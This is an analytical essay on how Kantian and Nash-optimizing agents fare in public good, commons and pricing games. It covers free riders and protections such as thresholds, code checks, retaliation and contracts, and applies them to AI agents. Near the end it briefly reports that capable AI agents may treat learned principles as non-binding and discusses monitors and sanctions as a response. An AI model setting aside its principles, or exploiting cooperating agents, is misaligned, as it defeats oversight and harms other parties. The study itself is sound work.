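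Under the members-only test, a Kantian agent supposes that all seven invest x while the Nash optimizer keeps its y tokens in the pool. It would then gain

x × (0.18 − 0.0025 × (7x + y))

which is largest at x = (72 − y)/14. The Nash optimizer meanwhile chooses y = 36 − 3.5x. Both hold when x is about 3.43 and y is 24. The seven Kantian agents then have 24 tokens in the pool between them, exactly as many as the Nash optimizer has alone. They behave like a single large player and get a single player's share, which they have to divide by seven.

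The whole-group test has a much worse result. Every Kantian agent with tokens in the pool wants to multiply all investments by 36/X, so it is content only when the pool holds 36 tokens. The Nash optimizer is content only when X + y = 72. Both conditions hold only if y is 36, which means that all the tokens in the pool are the Nash optimizer's and the Kantian agents have invested nothing.

Suppose all eight agents start by investing 4.5 tokens each, and one of them becomes a Nash optimizer. It raises its investment to 20.25, which brings the pool to 51.75 tokens. The Kantian agents would like everyone to multiply their investment by 36/51.75, so they reduce their own to 3.13 each. The Nash optimizer then expands again, which leaves the pool still too full, and the Kantian agents cut back again. After the third cut, each gains less than the 0.16 it would get in a group of Nash optimizers. After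 the tenth, each invests 0.84 tokens and gains 0.07. Their investments keep shrinking toward zero.

| Eight agents | Kantian investment | Nash investment | Each Kantian agent gains | Each Nash optimizer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Nash optimizer, fixed rule | 4.5 | 20.25 | 0.228 | 1.025 |
| One Nash optimizer, whole-group test | 0 | 36 | 0 | 3.24 |
| One Nash optimizer, members-only test | 3.43 | 24 | 0.206 | 1.44 |
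| All Kantian | 4.5 | – | 0.405 | – |
| All Nash | – | 8 | – | 0.16 |

The outcome of the whole-group test is Pareto efficient. The 36 tokens in the pool yield 3.24, the maximum possible, but the free rider gets all of it. An owner who monitored only total use of the resource would not detect the free riding.

This collapse depends on the Kantian agents imagining everyone's investment multiplied by the same factor. If they instead imagine adding the same number of tokens to everyone's investment, they stay in the pool and gain 0.196 each, while the Nash optimizer gains 1.57. In the public good game, imagining an equal addition leads them to contribute 10, as they do under the fixed rule.

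The fixed rule, which ignores the free rider, serves the Kantian agents best in the commons because the Nash optimizer adds half a token for every token they withdraw. If the seven could all commit to the same investment, knowing how the Nash optimizer would respond, they would choose about 5.14 tokens each and gain 0.231 each. The fixed rule prescribes slightly less than that, and both tests lead them to invest even less.

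For the same reason, a free rider in the commons may want the others to recognize it. If they use the members-only test but mistake the free rider for a Kantian agent, they keep investing 4.5 tokens and the free rider gains 1.025. If they recognize it, they cut back and it gains 1.44. In the public good game, the free rider would rather hide, because it earns 90.5 undetected and 81.5 if the others recognize it.

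The Nash optimizer earns more than the Kantian agents in every mixed case in the two tables. This holds in any symmetric, strictly monotone game in which the Kantian agents contribute more or take less than the Nash optimizer. If the Nash optimizer copied a Kantian agent's action, it would earn at least as much as the Kantian agents do now, because all of its companions are Kantian, while each Kantian agent has one companion that contributes less or takes more. The Nash optimizer chooses the action that gives it the most, so it earns at least what copying would give it.

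### Larger groups

In the public good game, one free rider does little harm to a large group. Under the fixed rule in a group of n agents, one Nash optimizer lowers each other agent's payoff by n − 1, from a starting payoff of n²/2. That is a loss of 18% in a group of ten but only 2% in a group of a hundred. The temptation to free-ride does not shrink in the same way, since an agent that drops the rule in a group of a hundred raises its own payoff from 5,000 to about 9,900.

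In the commons game, a single free rider does as much damage in a large group as in a small one. When 100 agents share the same pool, the Kantian investment is 0.36 tokens each. If one of them is a Nash optimizer, it responds to the other 99 by investing 18.18 tokens, about 50 times its Kantian share. This cuts each of the others' gains by about half, from 0.0324 to 0.0164. The optimizer itself gains about 25 times what it would as a Kantian agent.

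This calculation assumes that no agent runs short of tokens. If each of the eight agents in the original example had only ten tokens, the Nash optimizer would invest all ten, and each Kantian agent would gain 0.343 under the fixed rule instead of 0.228. The harm one free rider can do to a group that shares a commons thus depends heavily on how much a single agent can take. For software agents, the operator's budget or rate limit may determine that amount.

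### More than one Nash optimizer

With k Kantian agents in the public good game and 10 − k Nash optimizers, the total under the fixed rule is 9k + 10, and each Kantian agent earns 9k − 40. Six Kantian agents earn 14 each, more than the 9.5 they would get if all ten were Nash optimizers, but five earn only 5 each. In a group of n agents, the Kantian agents beat the all-Nash payoff only if there are more than (n + 1)/2 of them, so they need a majority.

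The other two versions hold up better, because the Kantian agents contribute less when there are fewer of them.

| Kantian agents among ten | Each earns, fixed rule | Each earns, whole-group test | Each earns, members-only test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 41 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| 6 | 14 | 21.8 | 22 |
| 5 | 5 | 17.1 | 17.5 |
| 3 | −13 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| 2 | −22 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | −31 | 6.3 | 9.5 |

Under the members-only test, each Kantian agent earns 9.5 + (k − 1)²/2, which is never below the all-Nash payoff. A lone Kantian agent has no other agents to universalize over, so it acts as a Nash optimizer.

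The Kantian agents can tolerate fewer Nash optimizers in the commons. The limit is two among the eight agents under the fixed rule and one under the members-only test.

| Nash optimizers among eight | Fixed rule: each Kantian agent, each Nash optimizer | Members-only test: each Kantian agent, each Nash optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.228, 1.025 | 0.206, 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.169, 0.563 | 0.135, 0.81 |
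| 3 | 0.139, 0.383 | 0.104, 0.518 |

Under the whole-group test, the Kantian agents end up with nothing no matter how many Nash optimizers there are. If there were two, only they would use the pool, and each would gain 1.44.

A larger group can tolerate a somewhat larger share of free riders. If a hundred agents use the commons and up to 32 of them are Nash optimizers, Kantian agents following the fixed rule still earn more than the all-Nash payoff. But the all-Nash payoff is very low, because a hundred Nash optimizers would waste nearly all of the surplus.

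### One Kantian agent and one Nash optimizer

A Kantian agent is in the weakest position when the only other agent is a Nash optimizer. Sloev and Lianos prove a general result for this case under the whole-group test. In their public good game, each of two agents gets b for every unit that either contributes and bears a private cost c(x) that rises ever faster with its own contribution x. Compared with a game between two Nash optimizers, the Kantian agent earns less and the Nash optimizer earns more.

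The Nash optimizer contributes x_N, the amount at which one more unit would cost exactly b. The Kantian agent imagines both contributions growing by the same small fraction, and it is content when

x × (c′(x) − b) = b × x_N

where c′(x) is the cost of one more unit. The right-hand side is positive, so c′(x) must be greater than b, and the Kantian agent contributes more than x_N. Each unit beyond x_N costs it more than b but brings it only b, so it would have done better to match the Nash optimizer. The Nash optimizer gets b from each of those units and pays nothing for them.

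With b = 1 and the cost x²/2 from the earlier example, the Nash optimizer contributes 1 and the Kantian agent about 1.62. The Kantian agent earns 1.31, compared with 1.5 if both were Nash optimizers and 2 if both were Kantian. The Nash optimizer earns 2.12, which is more than it would earn if both were Kantian. Under the fixed rule, the Kantian agent contributes 2 and earns only 1, while the Nash optimizer earns 2.5. Under the members-only test, both earn 1.5.

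The theorem does not hold for larger groups, where the Kantian agents also benefit from one another. In the group of ten, three Kantian agents are enough to raise their payoffs above the all-Nash payoff. Even for two agents, the result depends on measuring contributions from zero, and Sloev and Lianos avoid it by choosing a different reference point.

The trust game offers some evidence of how often people exploit a partner who acts in the Kantian way. In the experiment that Roemer cites, all 11 first movers who sent everything got something back, and nine of them got back at least what they had sent. But in six of the 34 games, the first mover sent a smaller amount and got nothing back. Students in a laboratory may be kinder than a program written to maximize one payoff.

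### Published models of mixed groups

Economists who study groups that mix Kantians and Nash optimizers had to decide which players a Kantian imagines changing their actions when she changes hers. *A brave new world?* (Grafton, Kompas and Long, 2017) gives each player a set of co-movers, the players she supposes would rescale their actions along with her. A Nash optimizer's only co-mover is herself. If every player's co-movers are the whole group, the result is a Kantian equilibrium.

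In a Kant–Nash equilibrium, each Kantian imagines only the other Kantians rescaling their actions with hers, while each Nash optimizer imagines changing only its own action. This matches the members-only test. Other papers call this an exclusive Kant–Nash equilibrium and use "inclusive" when Kantians imagine the Nash optimizers rescaling too, which matches the whole-group test. Grafton, Kompas and Long call the inclusive assumption obviously unrealistic. Their definition also allows a player to suppose that others would match only part of her change.

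They apply the members-only version to countries that emit greenhouse gases. The Kantian countries emit less than the Nash optimizers and behave like one merged country playing against them, as the seven agents in the commons do. As the share of Kantian countries rises, the environment improves and both types of country become better off.

The public good example behaves the same way, but the commons example does not. Under the members-only test, a lone Kantian agent in the commons gains 0.16, two gain 0.101 each, and three gain 0.088 each. They don't gain more than 0.16 each until there are seven. The Nash optimizers gain more with every agent that becomes Kantian. A country considering joining a small Kantian group would therefore want to know how much the countries outside it would increase their emissions in response.

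Bezin and Ponthière (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Socialization*, study shepherds who share a pasture. Their "Pure Kantians" follow the fixed rule, and their "Impure Kantians" apply the members-only test. They prove that Nash optimizers keep more sheep when Pure Kantians are present than when everyone is a Nash optimizer, because the Pure Kantians' restraint raises the return on each additional animal, as in the commons example.

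They also find that the pasture holds fewer animals with Pure Kantians than with the same share of Impure ones. In the commons example the order is reversed, with 51.75 tokens in the pool under the fixed rule and 48 under the members-only test. This is probably because each additional sheep is more trouble to its shepherd than the last, which limits how far a Nash optimizer expands, whereas every token costs the same.

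In Bezin and Ponthière's model, Kantians never die out, although Nash optimizers earn more. Parents put effort into passing on their own way of reasoning, and a Pure Kantian parent judges a child's choice by what would happen if everyone made it. A Nash-optimizing child always looks like a failure by that standard. The Kantians survive because their parents do not judge by actual earnings, so the result gives little reason to expect Kantian AI agents to survive when their owners compare earnings.

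Whether a free rider's advantage grows or shrinks as more agents cooperate also depends on the game. Long (2016) reports in *The Impacts of Other-Regarding Preferences and Ethical Choice on Environmental Outcomes* that Nash optimizers earn more than Kantians in Ghosh and Long's public good game, but by a smaller margin when there are more Kantians. In the ten-agent example, the margin is always 49.5 under the fixed rule. Under the members-only test, it grows with the number of Kantian agents, from 12 when there are five to 40 when there are nine.

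So far, the free rider has been a former Kantian. A newcomer instead adds a contribution without taking one away. *Group Size, Kant-Nash Interaction, and Public Goods* (Lamprecht, 2025) finds that inclusive Kantians can still lose by admitting a Nash optimizer who contributes. In a larger group, each Kantian imagines more people sharing the work, and so underestimates how much it must give up to provide the public good.

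The same effect exists in the public good example, but it is tiny. Nine Kantian agents alone would each contribute 9 and earn 40.5. If a Nash optimizer joined and contributed 1, they would each earn 41.5 if they kept contributing 9. Under the whole-group test, they each raise their contribution to 9.11 and earn 41.494, which is still more than they earned without the optimizer. In the commons, a Nash optimizer leaves the Kantian agents worse off under every version. Seven Kantian agents with the pool to themselves would gain 0.463 each, about twice what they gain under the best version when the optimizer is present.

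In resource models that run over many periods, the outlook is better for the resource than for the Kantians. *A Dynamic Game with Interaction between Kantian Players and Nashian Players* (2019) shows that a large enough fraction of Kantians can substantially mitigate the tragedy of the commons without external punishment. The total gain in the one-period example is consistent with this. With one Nash optimizer and the fixed rule, the eight agents together gain 2.62, compared with 1.28 when all are Nash optimizers, but the one Nash optimizer gets 39% of the 2.62.

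### Partial Kantians

Agents may also be partly Kantian. In Kordonis's (2016) *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation*, each player imagines belonging to a virtual group whose members all follow the same strategy. The group can be any part of the population, and one player may include another who does not include her. The members-only test is close to the special case in which every Kantian imagines a group of all the Kantians and no one else.

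In Kordonis's fishing game, a fisher who puts in effort u, when the average effort is ū, catches (1 − ū)u and bears a cost of u². If every fisher's virtual group is a fraction α of the population, each chooses

u = 1/(3 + α)

When all fishers are Nash optimizers, each chooses an effort of 1/3 and earns 0.111, whereas fishers who are all fully Kantian choose 1/4 and earn 0.125. A lone Nash optimizer among full Kantians would choose 3/8 and earn 0.141. Free riding raises its payoff by only an eighth because each added unit of effort is more burdensome than the last. The others lose nothing, since Kordonis assumes so many fishers that no individual affects the average. Such a model cannot show the damage that one unconstrained agent did to the other 99 in the commons.

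Differences in how moral people are can themselves cause problems. Eichner and Runkel, in *Homo Oeconomicus as the Homo Moralis’ Party Pooper*, give the contributors to a public good different degrees of morality in Alger and Weibull's sense. They find that these differences have a polarization effect, weakening the incentive to contribute for people of below-average morality and strengthening it for people of above-average morality. Moral behaviour may then fail to solve the coordination problem or even make it worse. The polarization effect does not occur in the ten-agent example, where a *homo moralis* contributes 1 + 9κ whoever the others are.

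### When the free rider follows the others

Kantian agents fare better in some games because a Nash optimizer responds to their restraint with some restraint of its own. *Moral Geometry* gives an example in which two firms set prices. Each firm has no costs, and the number of units it sells is 10 minus its own price plus half the other firm's price. A Nash optimizer's best price is 5 plus a quarter of its rival's price, so when a Kantian firm charges more, the Nash firm also charges a little more.

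| Two firms | Kantian price | Nash price | Kantian profit | Nash profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Nash | – | 6.67 | – | 44.4 |
| Both Kantian | 10 | – | 50 | – |
| One of each, fixed rule | 10 | 7.5 | 37.5 | 56.3 |
| One of each, whole-group test | 8.57 | 7.14 | 42.9 | 51.0 |

Only the figures for two Nash firms come from the paper; the rest are calculated from the same demand function. Under the whole-group test, a firm that drops the rule lowers the Kantian firm's profit by 7.1 but raises its own only from 50 to 51, so it has very little incentive to free ride. Customers, who are not players in this game, would be better off if both firms were Nash optimizers.

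Kantian firms in such markets can earn more than they would if every firm were a Nash firm. But they cannot earn more than identical Nash firms in the same market, because a Nash firm could copy the Kantian price and would face more high-priced rivals than a Kantian firm does. Long writes in a footnote that Kantian firms can achieve higher payoffs than Nash firms, and his comparison with profitable mergers suggests he means higher than they would get in an all-Nash market.

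For example, suppose each of three firms sells 10 units minus its own price plus a quarter of each rival's price. If two of them use the members-only test and the third is a Nash optimizer, the two earn 45.9 each and the third earns 48.4. If all three were Nash optimizers, each would earn 44.4. In the commons, however, two agents that used the test among six Nash optimizers would do worse than if they were Nash optimizers too.

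Countries that compete for capital by lowering their taxes may be in a similar position to the firms. Eichner and Pethig find in *Kant-Nash tax competition* that a Kantian country sets a higher tax than a Nash optimizer would, whatever the other country's rate. The race to the bottom is weaker between one country of each type than between two Nash optimizers.

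## Ways to protect Kantian agents from free riders

A protection can limit what Kantian agents lose to a free rider or take away what the free rider gains. Many proposals do only one. The members-only test, for example, guarantees each Kantian agent in the ten-agent public good at least the 9.5 it would earn if everyone were a Nash optimizer. But an agent can still raise its own payoff from 50 to 81.5 by dropping the rule, so its owner has a reason to make it do so.

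### Cooperating only when enough others do

Roemer thinks that people who follow the Kantian rule regardless of what others do are fairly rare. He thinks many more are conditional Kantians, who take the Kantian action once they see that the share of the group taking it has reached their personal threshold. He calls people "saints" if their threshold is zero, because they cooperate even if nobody else does. A Nash optimizer never cooperates, however many others do.

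Let Q(q) be the share of the population whose threshold for cooperating is at most q. If a share q cooperates today, a share Q(q) will want to cooperate tomorrow, so cooperation spreads while Q(q) is greater than q and shrinks while Q(q) is less than q. At a stable point Q(q) equals q, and the group returns there after a small disturbance.

Suppose each agent in the ten-agent public good contributes either 10 or 1, and contributes 10 only if the number of other agents who did so in the previous round is at least its threshold. The ten thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. If nobody cooperates at the start, the agent with a threshold of 0, the saint, contributes 10 in the first round, the agent with a threshold of 1 joins in the second, and by the tenth round everyone is cooperating. If the saint's threshold were 1 instead, nobody would ever start, even though every agent would cooperate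 if enough others did. Roemer suspects that nearly every successful case of Kantian cooperation began with a few saints.

If a Nash optimizer replaces the agent whose threshold is 3, the agent that needs nine cooperating companions sees only eight and stops cooperating. Then the agent that needs eight sees only seven and stops, and so on until only the agents with thresholds of 0, 1 and 2 still cooperate. Those three earn −13 each, while the seven that contribute 1 earn 36.5 each.

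In a draft of *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism*, Roemer (2017) describes strikes that fall apart in this way when a few Nash optimizers cross the picket line. He adds in a note to the published version that this would not happen at the stable equilibrium in his diagram, where some people already don't cooperate.

A designer can choose better thresholds than these. Under the fixed rule, a Kantian agent earns more than the all-Nash payoff only if at least six of the ten agents contribute 10, so each Kantian agent should require at least five others to cooperate. The Kantian agents then keep cooperating when the group includes up to four Nash optimizers. If there are more, everyone soon falls back to contributing 1 and earns 9.5.

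To use this protection, an agent needs to know only how many others cooperated last time, not why. But a single Nash optimizer among nine such agents still earns 90.5, because each of the nine sees enough others cooperating to continue. The agents also need either a history of cooperation or five saints willing to earn only 5 each in the first round. Roemer accepts a similar limit for people. In the 2017 draft, he writes that trust comes from past experience and that Nash equilibrium is the rational solution of a game that really is played only once.

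### Will Nash optimizers take over?

If owners copy whichever agents earn the most, Kantian agents also compete with Nash optimizers for a place in the population. Curry and Roemer (2012) study this competition in *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization*. In their model, agents from a large population meet in random pairs, and the type with the higher average payoff becomes more common. A type is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers of another type would earn less and die out.

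The result depends on whether agents can see each other's type. If they can, Curry and Roemer's Kantians cooperate with each other and act as Nash optimizers against everyone else. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two Kantians each get 3, while players in any other pair each get 1. If half the population is Kantian, Kantians average 2 and Nash optimizers average 1. Curry and Roemer conclude that Kantians drive Nash optimizers to extinction.

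If types are hidden, every agent meets the same mix of partners, and no partner can treat it differently because of its type. Defecting gives a higher payoff against any partner, so Nash optimizers get a higher average payoff than any agent that cooperates. When half the population is Kantian and cooperates, Kantians average 1.5 and Nash optimizers average 3.

Hidden Kantians do adjust to the risk. Curry and Roemer assume that they know the share ν of Nash optimizers in the population and expect other Kantians to choose as they do. A Kantian that cooperates with probability p then expects

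ν(1 − p) + (1 − ν)(1 + 3p − p²)

This leads it to cooperate every time if ν is at most 1/2, and never if ν is at least 3/4. The Kantians in this example therefore survive, but their share of the population falls toward a quarter, where they defect like everyone else and earn the same.

Curry and Roemer find the same pattern in the dictator game. When types are visible, Kantians split the dollar equally with each other. When they are hidden and half the population are Nash optimizers, a Kantian whose utility is the square root of the money keeps 80 cents. A Nash optimizer keeps the whole dollar and is still better off than the Kantian.

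A secret signal could let Kantians recognize each other, but only until a Nash optimizer learned to send it. Curry and Roemer still see a use for signals when players can punish each other later. Without them, a player who defects could claim to have mistaken the other for a Nash optimizer. If both had signalled that they were Kantian, that excuse would fail.

Kantians may fail to take over even in games of pure coordination, where cooperation conflicts with nobody's interest. Laslier (2020), in *Do Kantians drive others to extinction?*, disputes Roemer's claim that they always do. In the earlier file-format example, two programs each earn 2 if both use the new format, 1 if both use the old one and 0 otherwise. If a share k of the population is Kantian and uses the new format while the Nash optimizers all use the old one, Kantians average 2k and Nash optimizers 1 − k. Kantians therefore earn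 less if they make up less than a third of the population. If they make up more than a third, a Nash optimizer that notices will switch to the new format too. Once all have switched, both types earn 2, and neither drives out the other.

All of this assumes random pairing. If agents tend to meet their own type, cooperation can survive without anyone recognizing anyone. Suppose that a share σ of agents always meet their own type while the rest meet at random, and that Kantians always cooperate. In the same prisoner's dilemma, Kantians earn more than Nash optimizers if

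3σ − 1 > (1 − σ)k

This holds for every k if σ is greater than 1/2, and for no k if σ is less than 1/3. At σ = 0.4, the Kantian share of the population settles at one third.

Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Evolution leads to Kantian morality*, prove that in groups of any size with hidden types, selfishness is unstable if agents are even slightly more likely to meet their own type. They also prove that the stable degree of morality equals the strength of that tendency, σ. In the two-agent public good, this would favour an agent that contributes 1 + σ, or 1.4 if σ is 0.4. A fully Kantian agent contributes 2, which is too much unless it meets only its own type.

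A platform could protect Kantian agents by controlling which agents interact. The agents would not have to recognize each other, but whoever assigns them to groups would need some information about their types.

### Measuring from the Nash level

Sloev and Lianos look for a Kantian agent that can face a Nash optimizer without switching to Nash optimization. Their agent imagines multiplying only the part of a contribution above the Nash level.

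In the two-agent public good, the Nash level is 1. Measured from that level, a Nash optimizer's contribution is zero, and multiplying it by any factor leaves it at zero. The Kantian agent therefore treats the other agent's contribution as fixed at 1 and chooses what is best for itself, which is also to contribute 1. Both agents earn 1.5, so the free rider has no advantage.

Two Kantian agents still contribute 2 each and earn 2 each. In a population with a share k of Kantians, Kantians earn 1.5 + 0.5k on average, while Nash optimizers earn 1.5. Only the Kantian type is evolutionarily stable. Even a few Kantians who enter a population of Nash optimizers earn more on average, because they sometimes meet each other.

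But if both Kantian agents contribute 1, neither wants to rescale, since both contributions count as zero on the new scale. Sloev and Lianos assume that two Kantians select the better of these equilibria and that agents can see each other's types. If types were hidden, an agent whose partner contributes 1 couldn't tell whether the partner was a Nash optimizer or another Kantian stuck at the Nash level. With the new scale, the agent doesn't need a second decision rule, but it still needs to know its partner's type.

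Sloev and Lianos consider only pairs. In larger groups, the free rider's advantage returns. Let k of n agents be Kantian, each contributing 1 + z, while the others contribute 1. A Kantian agent that imagines multiplying every z by r expects to earn

k(1 + rz) + (n − k) − (1 + rz)²/2

This is largest when 1 + rz = k, so the Kantian agents have no reason to change their contributions once each contributes k. They would contribute the same amount under the members-only test, which also holds the Nash optimizers' contributions fixed.

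In a group of two Kantian agents and one free rider, each Kantian contributes 2 and the free rider contributes 1, for a total of 5. Each Kantian earns 3 and the free rider earns 4.5. The two Kantians have a reason to cooperate with each other, and anyone else in the group benefits from what they contribute. In Sloev and Lianos's pairs, a Kantian facing a free rider has no other Kantian to cooperate with, so the free rider has nothing to exploit.

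The same idea is useful in the commons, although it works differently there. When all agents are Nash optimizers, each invests 8 tokens. If seven Kantian agents each invest z tokens less than 8, the Nash optimizer invests 3.5z tokens more than 8. If the Kantian agents imagine multiplying all these differences by a common factor, including the optimizer's, they predict exactly how the optimizer would respond if they all held back more or less.

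The seven Kantian agents settle at about 5.14 tokens each and gain 0.231, the most that seven agents could secure by committing to a common investment. The optimizer invests 18 tokens and gains 0.81. The Kantian agents do better this way than under the fixed rule, the whole-group test or the members-only test, but an agent that drops the rule still doubles its gain from 0.405 to 0.81. This extension goes beyond Sloev and Lianos's model, which covers only public goods to which the Nash optimizer always contributes the same amount.

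### Owners who choose the rule

Suppose that each owner has one agent and can choose whether it joins a Kantian group that uses the members-only test. Everyone can see who has joined. In the public good with n agents, a group of k members contributes k each, and each member earns

k²/2 + n − k

If one member leaves, the remaining k − 1 members reduce their contributions to k − 1, and the agent that left contributes 1. It then earns

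(k − 1)² + n − k + 1/2

The gain from leaving is the difference, which simplifies to

(k − 1)(k − 3)/2

A member of a pair loses by leaving, a member of a group of three neither gains nor loses, and a member of any larger group gains. The formula does not depend on the size of the whole population, so the limit is three members whether there are ten agents or a hundred.

| Members among ten agents | Each member earns by staying | One member earns by leaving |
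|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 6 | 22 | 29.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

When one of ten members leaves, the others contribute less in response, but not by enough to deter it from leaving. The agent that leaves saves 49.5 in costs. It loses 9 because it contributes less itself and another 9 because each of the nine others contributes one unit less. Making types visible therefore protects the members from large losses but does not hold a large group together.

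In the commons, no members-only group of two or more is stable, because a member can gain more by leaving. In a group of two, each member gains 0.101 but could gain 0.16 by leaving. Even when all eight agents belong, leaving raises an agent's gain from 0.405 to 1.44.

An owner who sets the rule for a whole fleet faces a different choice, because withdrawing one agent hurts the owner's other agents. Suppose three owners each run three agents in the public good, and each owner cares about the combined payoff of its own three. If all nine agents are in the group, each contributes 9 and earns 40.5. If one owner withdraws its fleet, the other six agents contribute 6 each. That owner then does best by having its own agents contribute 3 each, because each unit brings the fleet three units of benefit. Each of its agents again earns 40.5, so the owner gains nothing by withdrawing.

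The same calculation applies to equal fleets of any size. A group of up to three fleets is stable, but in a group of four or more, a fleet gains by withdrawing. The limit of three therefore applies to the number of owners, so thousands of agents could remain in a Kantian group if only two or three companies controlled them.

Cooperation is harder to maintain when owners have fleets of different sizes. If one owner has nine of the ten agents and another has one, the small owner can raise its agent's payoff from 50 to 81.5 by withdrawing. The large owner's agents will still contribute 9 each, since that is best for their fleet, and each earns 41.5.

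### Agents that read each other's code

Software agents, unlike people, can make their actions depend on each other's programs. In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts, and no player can gain by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect", each gets 3. A player that submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1.

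*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* adapts this idea to Kantian agents. In its Kantian program equilibrium, all agents run one common program that leads only to Pareto-efficient outcomes, and no other such program would give a better set of expected payoffs. This definition does not rule out that an agent could gain by running a different program, so the paper adds protection separately. Each agent checks the others' programs and follows the common one only if all of them do. Alternatively, the agents could hand their decisions to a mediator, which follows the common program for everyone if all agents have adopted it and otherwise plays as a Nash optimizer.

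Ten agents could protect the public good by each running the program "contribute 10 if all ten programs are identical, and otherwise contribute 1". An agent that drops this program earns 9.5 instead of 50, so it gains nothing by free riding. But the Kantian agents also fall to 9.5 if the tenth agent is only faulty or out of date. A more forgiving program would apply the members-only test to whichever agents have matching code. Nine of them would then earn 41.5 each, but the tenth would again earn 81.5. The strict program works best when every owner knows about it in advance and responds to incentives, while the forgiving one loses less when strangers or faulty agents are common.

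The paper also calls program equilibria fragile because they depend on how the programs are compared. If their text must match, a harmless edit to a comment can end cooperation. If only their behaviour must match, someone has to work out what a different program will do. The Kantian version also applies only to some of the games in which all agents have the same available actions.

For language-model agents, an exact match would have to cover the weights, the instructions and any software that can change the model's output. A company can check this for its own copies, but a competitor would usually be unwilling to reveal all of it. Even a company with full access would find it hard to predict a different model's behavior from its weights.

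### Retaliation

Agents that meet repeatedly can respond to what others do without reading their code. Foolproof Cooperative Learning, an algorithm by Alexis Jacq and colleagues, learns to play a form of tit-for-tat. It cooperates with copies of itself and retaliates against an agent that departs from the cooperative strategy, so that selfish learners cannot exploit it.

With only two players, it is easy to direct retaliation at the free rider. In the ten-agent public good, the obvious way for the other nine to retaliate is to contribute less, but they also hurt one another by doing so. Suppose one agent contributes 1 for a round, everyone contributes 1 in the next round, and cooperation then resumes. The free rider gains 40.5 in the first round and loses 40.5 in the second, so one round of retaliation exactly cancels its gain, and a second would leave it with a net loss. But each of the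 other nine loses 9 when the free rider defects and another 40.5 in every round of retaliation.

The agents also have to observe contributions accurately. If they mistake a failed upload for free riding, they lose as much from retaliating as they would against a real free rider, but they deter no one. If everyone knows which round is the last, a Nash optimizer can free ride in that round because the other agents can't retaliate afterward.

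A punishment aimed only at the free rider would harm the group less, but someone has to carry it out. Roemer gives the example of lobster fishers in Maine. When a fisher put out too many nets, others first left messages on the offender's buoys. After a second offence, a committee visited the offender, and after a third, the fishers destroyed the nets.

Punishing takes effort and can be risky, so a Nash optimizer would leave it to others. Other fishers could punish those who fail to punish, but then someone would have to punish any of them who failed to do so. If this chain has a known end, the last punishers have no reason to act, so those before them have no punishment to fear, and in the end no one punishes. Roemer finds it implausible to explain cooperation by an endless chain of punishments. He proposes that punishers are themselves Kantian and punish because they would like everyone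 assigned to the job to do the same.

Suppose, for example, that each of the nine loyal agents in the public good game can give up c of its own payoff to reduce the free rider's payoff by 6. If all nine do so, the free rider loses 54, more than the 40.5 it gained, and it cooperates from then on. If only eight do so, it loses 48, which is still more than it gained, so a Nash optimizer would leave the punishing to the other eight. A Kantian agent compares everyone punishing with nobody punishing. Ending the free riding is worth 9 per round to it, so it punishes if c is less than 9, even if only one more round follows.

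The objection is that this explains the punishment by the same Kantian rule the punishment is supposed to protect. If agents can be Nash optimizers when deciding whether to contribute, they can also be Nash optimizers when deciding whether to punish, so the group needs enough Kantian punishers as well as enough Kantian contributors. In the example, if two agents refused to punish, the free rider would lose only 42, and if a third refused, free riding would be profitable again.

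It is also unclear whether the rule tells anyone to punish, because "contribute" and "contribute, and punish those who don't" lead to the same outcome if everyone follows them, as with the two maxims for the prisoner's dilemma. Roemer avoids the problem by asking what the assigned punishers should do after someone has cheated. But this treats the cheater's action as given, as the members-only test does.

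In the 2017 draft, Roemer acknowledges that Nash optimization can explain punishment without an endless game, as long as the number of rounds is indefinite. Many software agents interact with no known final round, so fear of later retaliation could be enough to keep them cooperating. Roemer replies in the same draft that many people do the right thing without such fear, and that punishment may be necessary only for a small number of Nash optimizers. This is plausible for people, but an owner who designs an agent can decide directly whether it should punish.

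### Contracts and sanctions

An outside authority can take over the punishing. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose a "governance graph" for groups of AI agents, which sets out who may act, what monitors can observe, which actions are penalised and how to record and review evidence. Prizes and sanctions are meant to make compliance each agent's best response. Pierucci and colleagues want these outside controls because they doubt that training alone can guarantee good behaviour, since capable agents may treat learned principles as non-binding when these get in the way of a goal. An agent trained to follow the Kantian rule could treat that rule the same way.

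In the public good, a payment of 9 for every unit contributed would lead a Nash optimizer to contribute 10 units. Each unit would then bring it 10, the payment plus its own benefit, which is what the unit is worth to the whole group. If the authority funds the payments by charging all ten agents equally, each ends up with 50. In the commons, a fee of about 0.079 per token would lead eight Nash optimizers to invest 4.5 tokens each. The authority would have to return the money, because the fee would leave each agent with only 0.05, less than the 0.16 it gained without any rules. Equal refunds would raise this to 0.405.

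With these incentives, the agents do not need to be Kantian, but the authority has to know the right price and measure what each agent does. Failures to do so cause the gaps that Huang and colleagues find in contracts between AI agents. They model a contract's language as sorting possible situations into cells. The contract can distinguish between cells but has to treat all situations within a cell alike. A cell is "incontractible" if no single combination of actions is best in every situation it contains.

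For example, suppose the public good is useful in half of all weeks and worthless in the other half, and the agents know which kind of week it is. The best outcome is for everyone to contribute 10 in useful weeks and nothing in the others, which gives each agent an average payoff of 25. Nash optimizers without a contract contribute 1 in useful weeks and average 4.75. A contract can pay them for each unit they contribute, but its terms can't depend on the kind of week, so it must pay the same rate in worthless weeks. The best rate is 4.5 per unit, which leads the agents to contribute 5.5 in useful weeks and 4.5 in worthless ones, for an average payoff of about 14.9. Kantian agents with the same information would get the full 25 without a contract.

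Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not hold if contracts can cover every relevant situation or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. It shows where cooperative agents could add something to a contract, but not how often real contracts have such gaps.

Huang and colleagues call for certification because using cooperative agents to close a gap creates a new opening for free riders. They warn that even one selfish agent can make a cooperative group collapse, and that it gains the most when no other exploiter competes with it. Agents might certify each other by checking source code, much as in program equilibrium.

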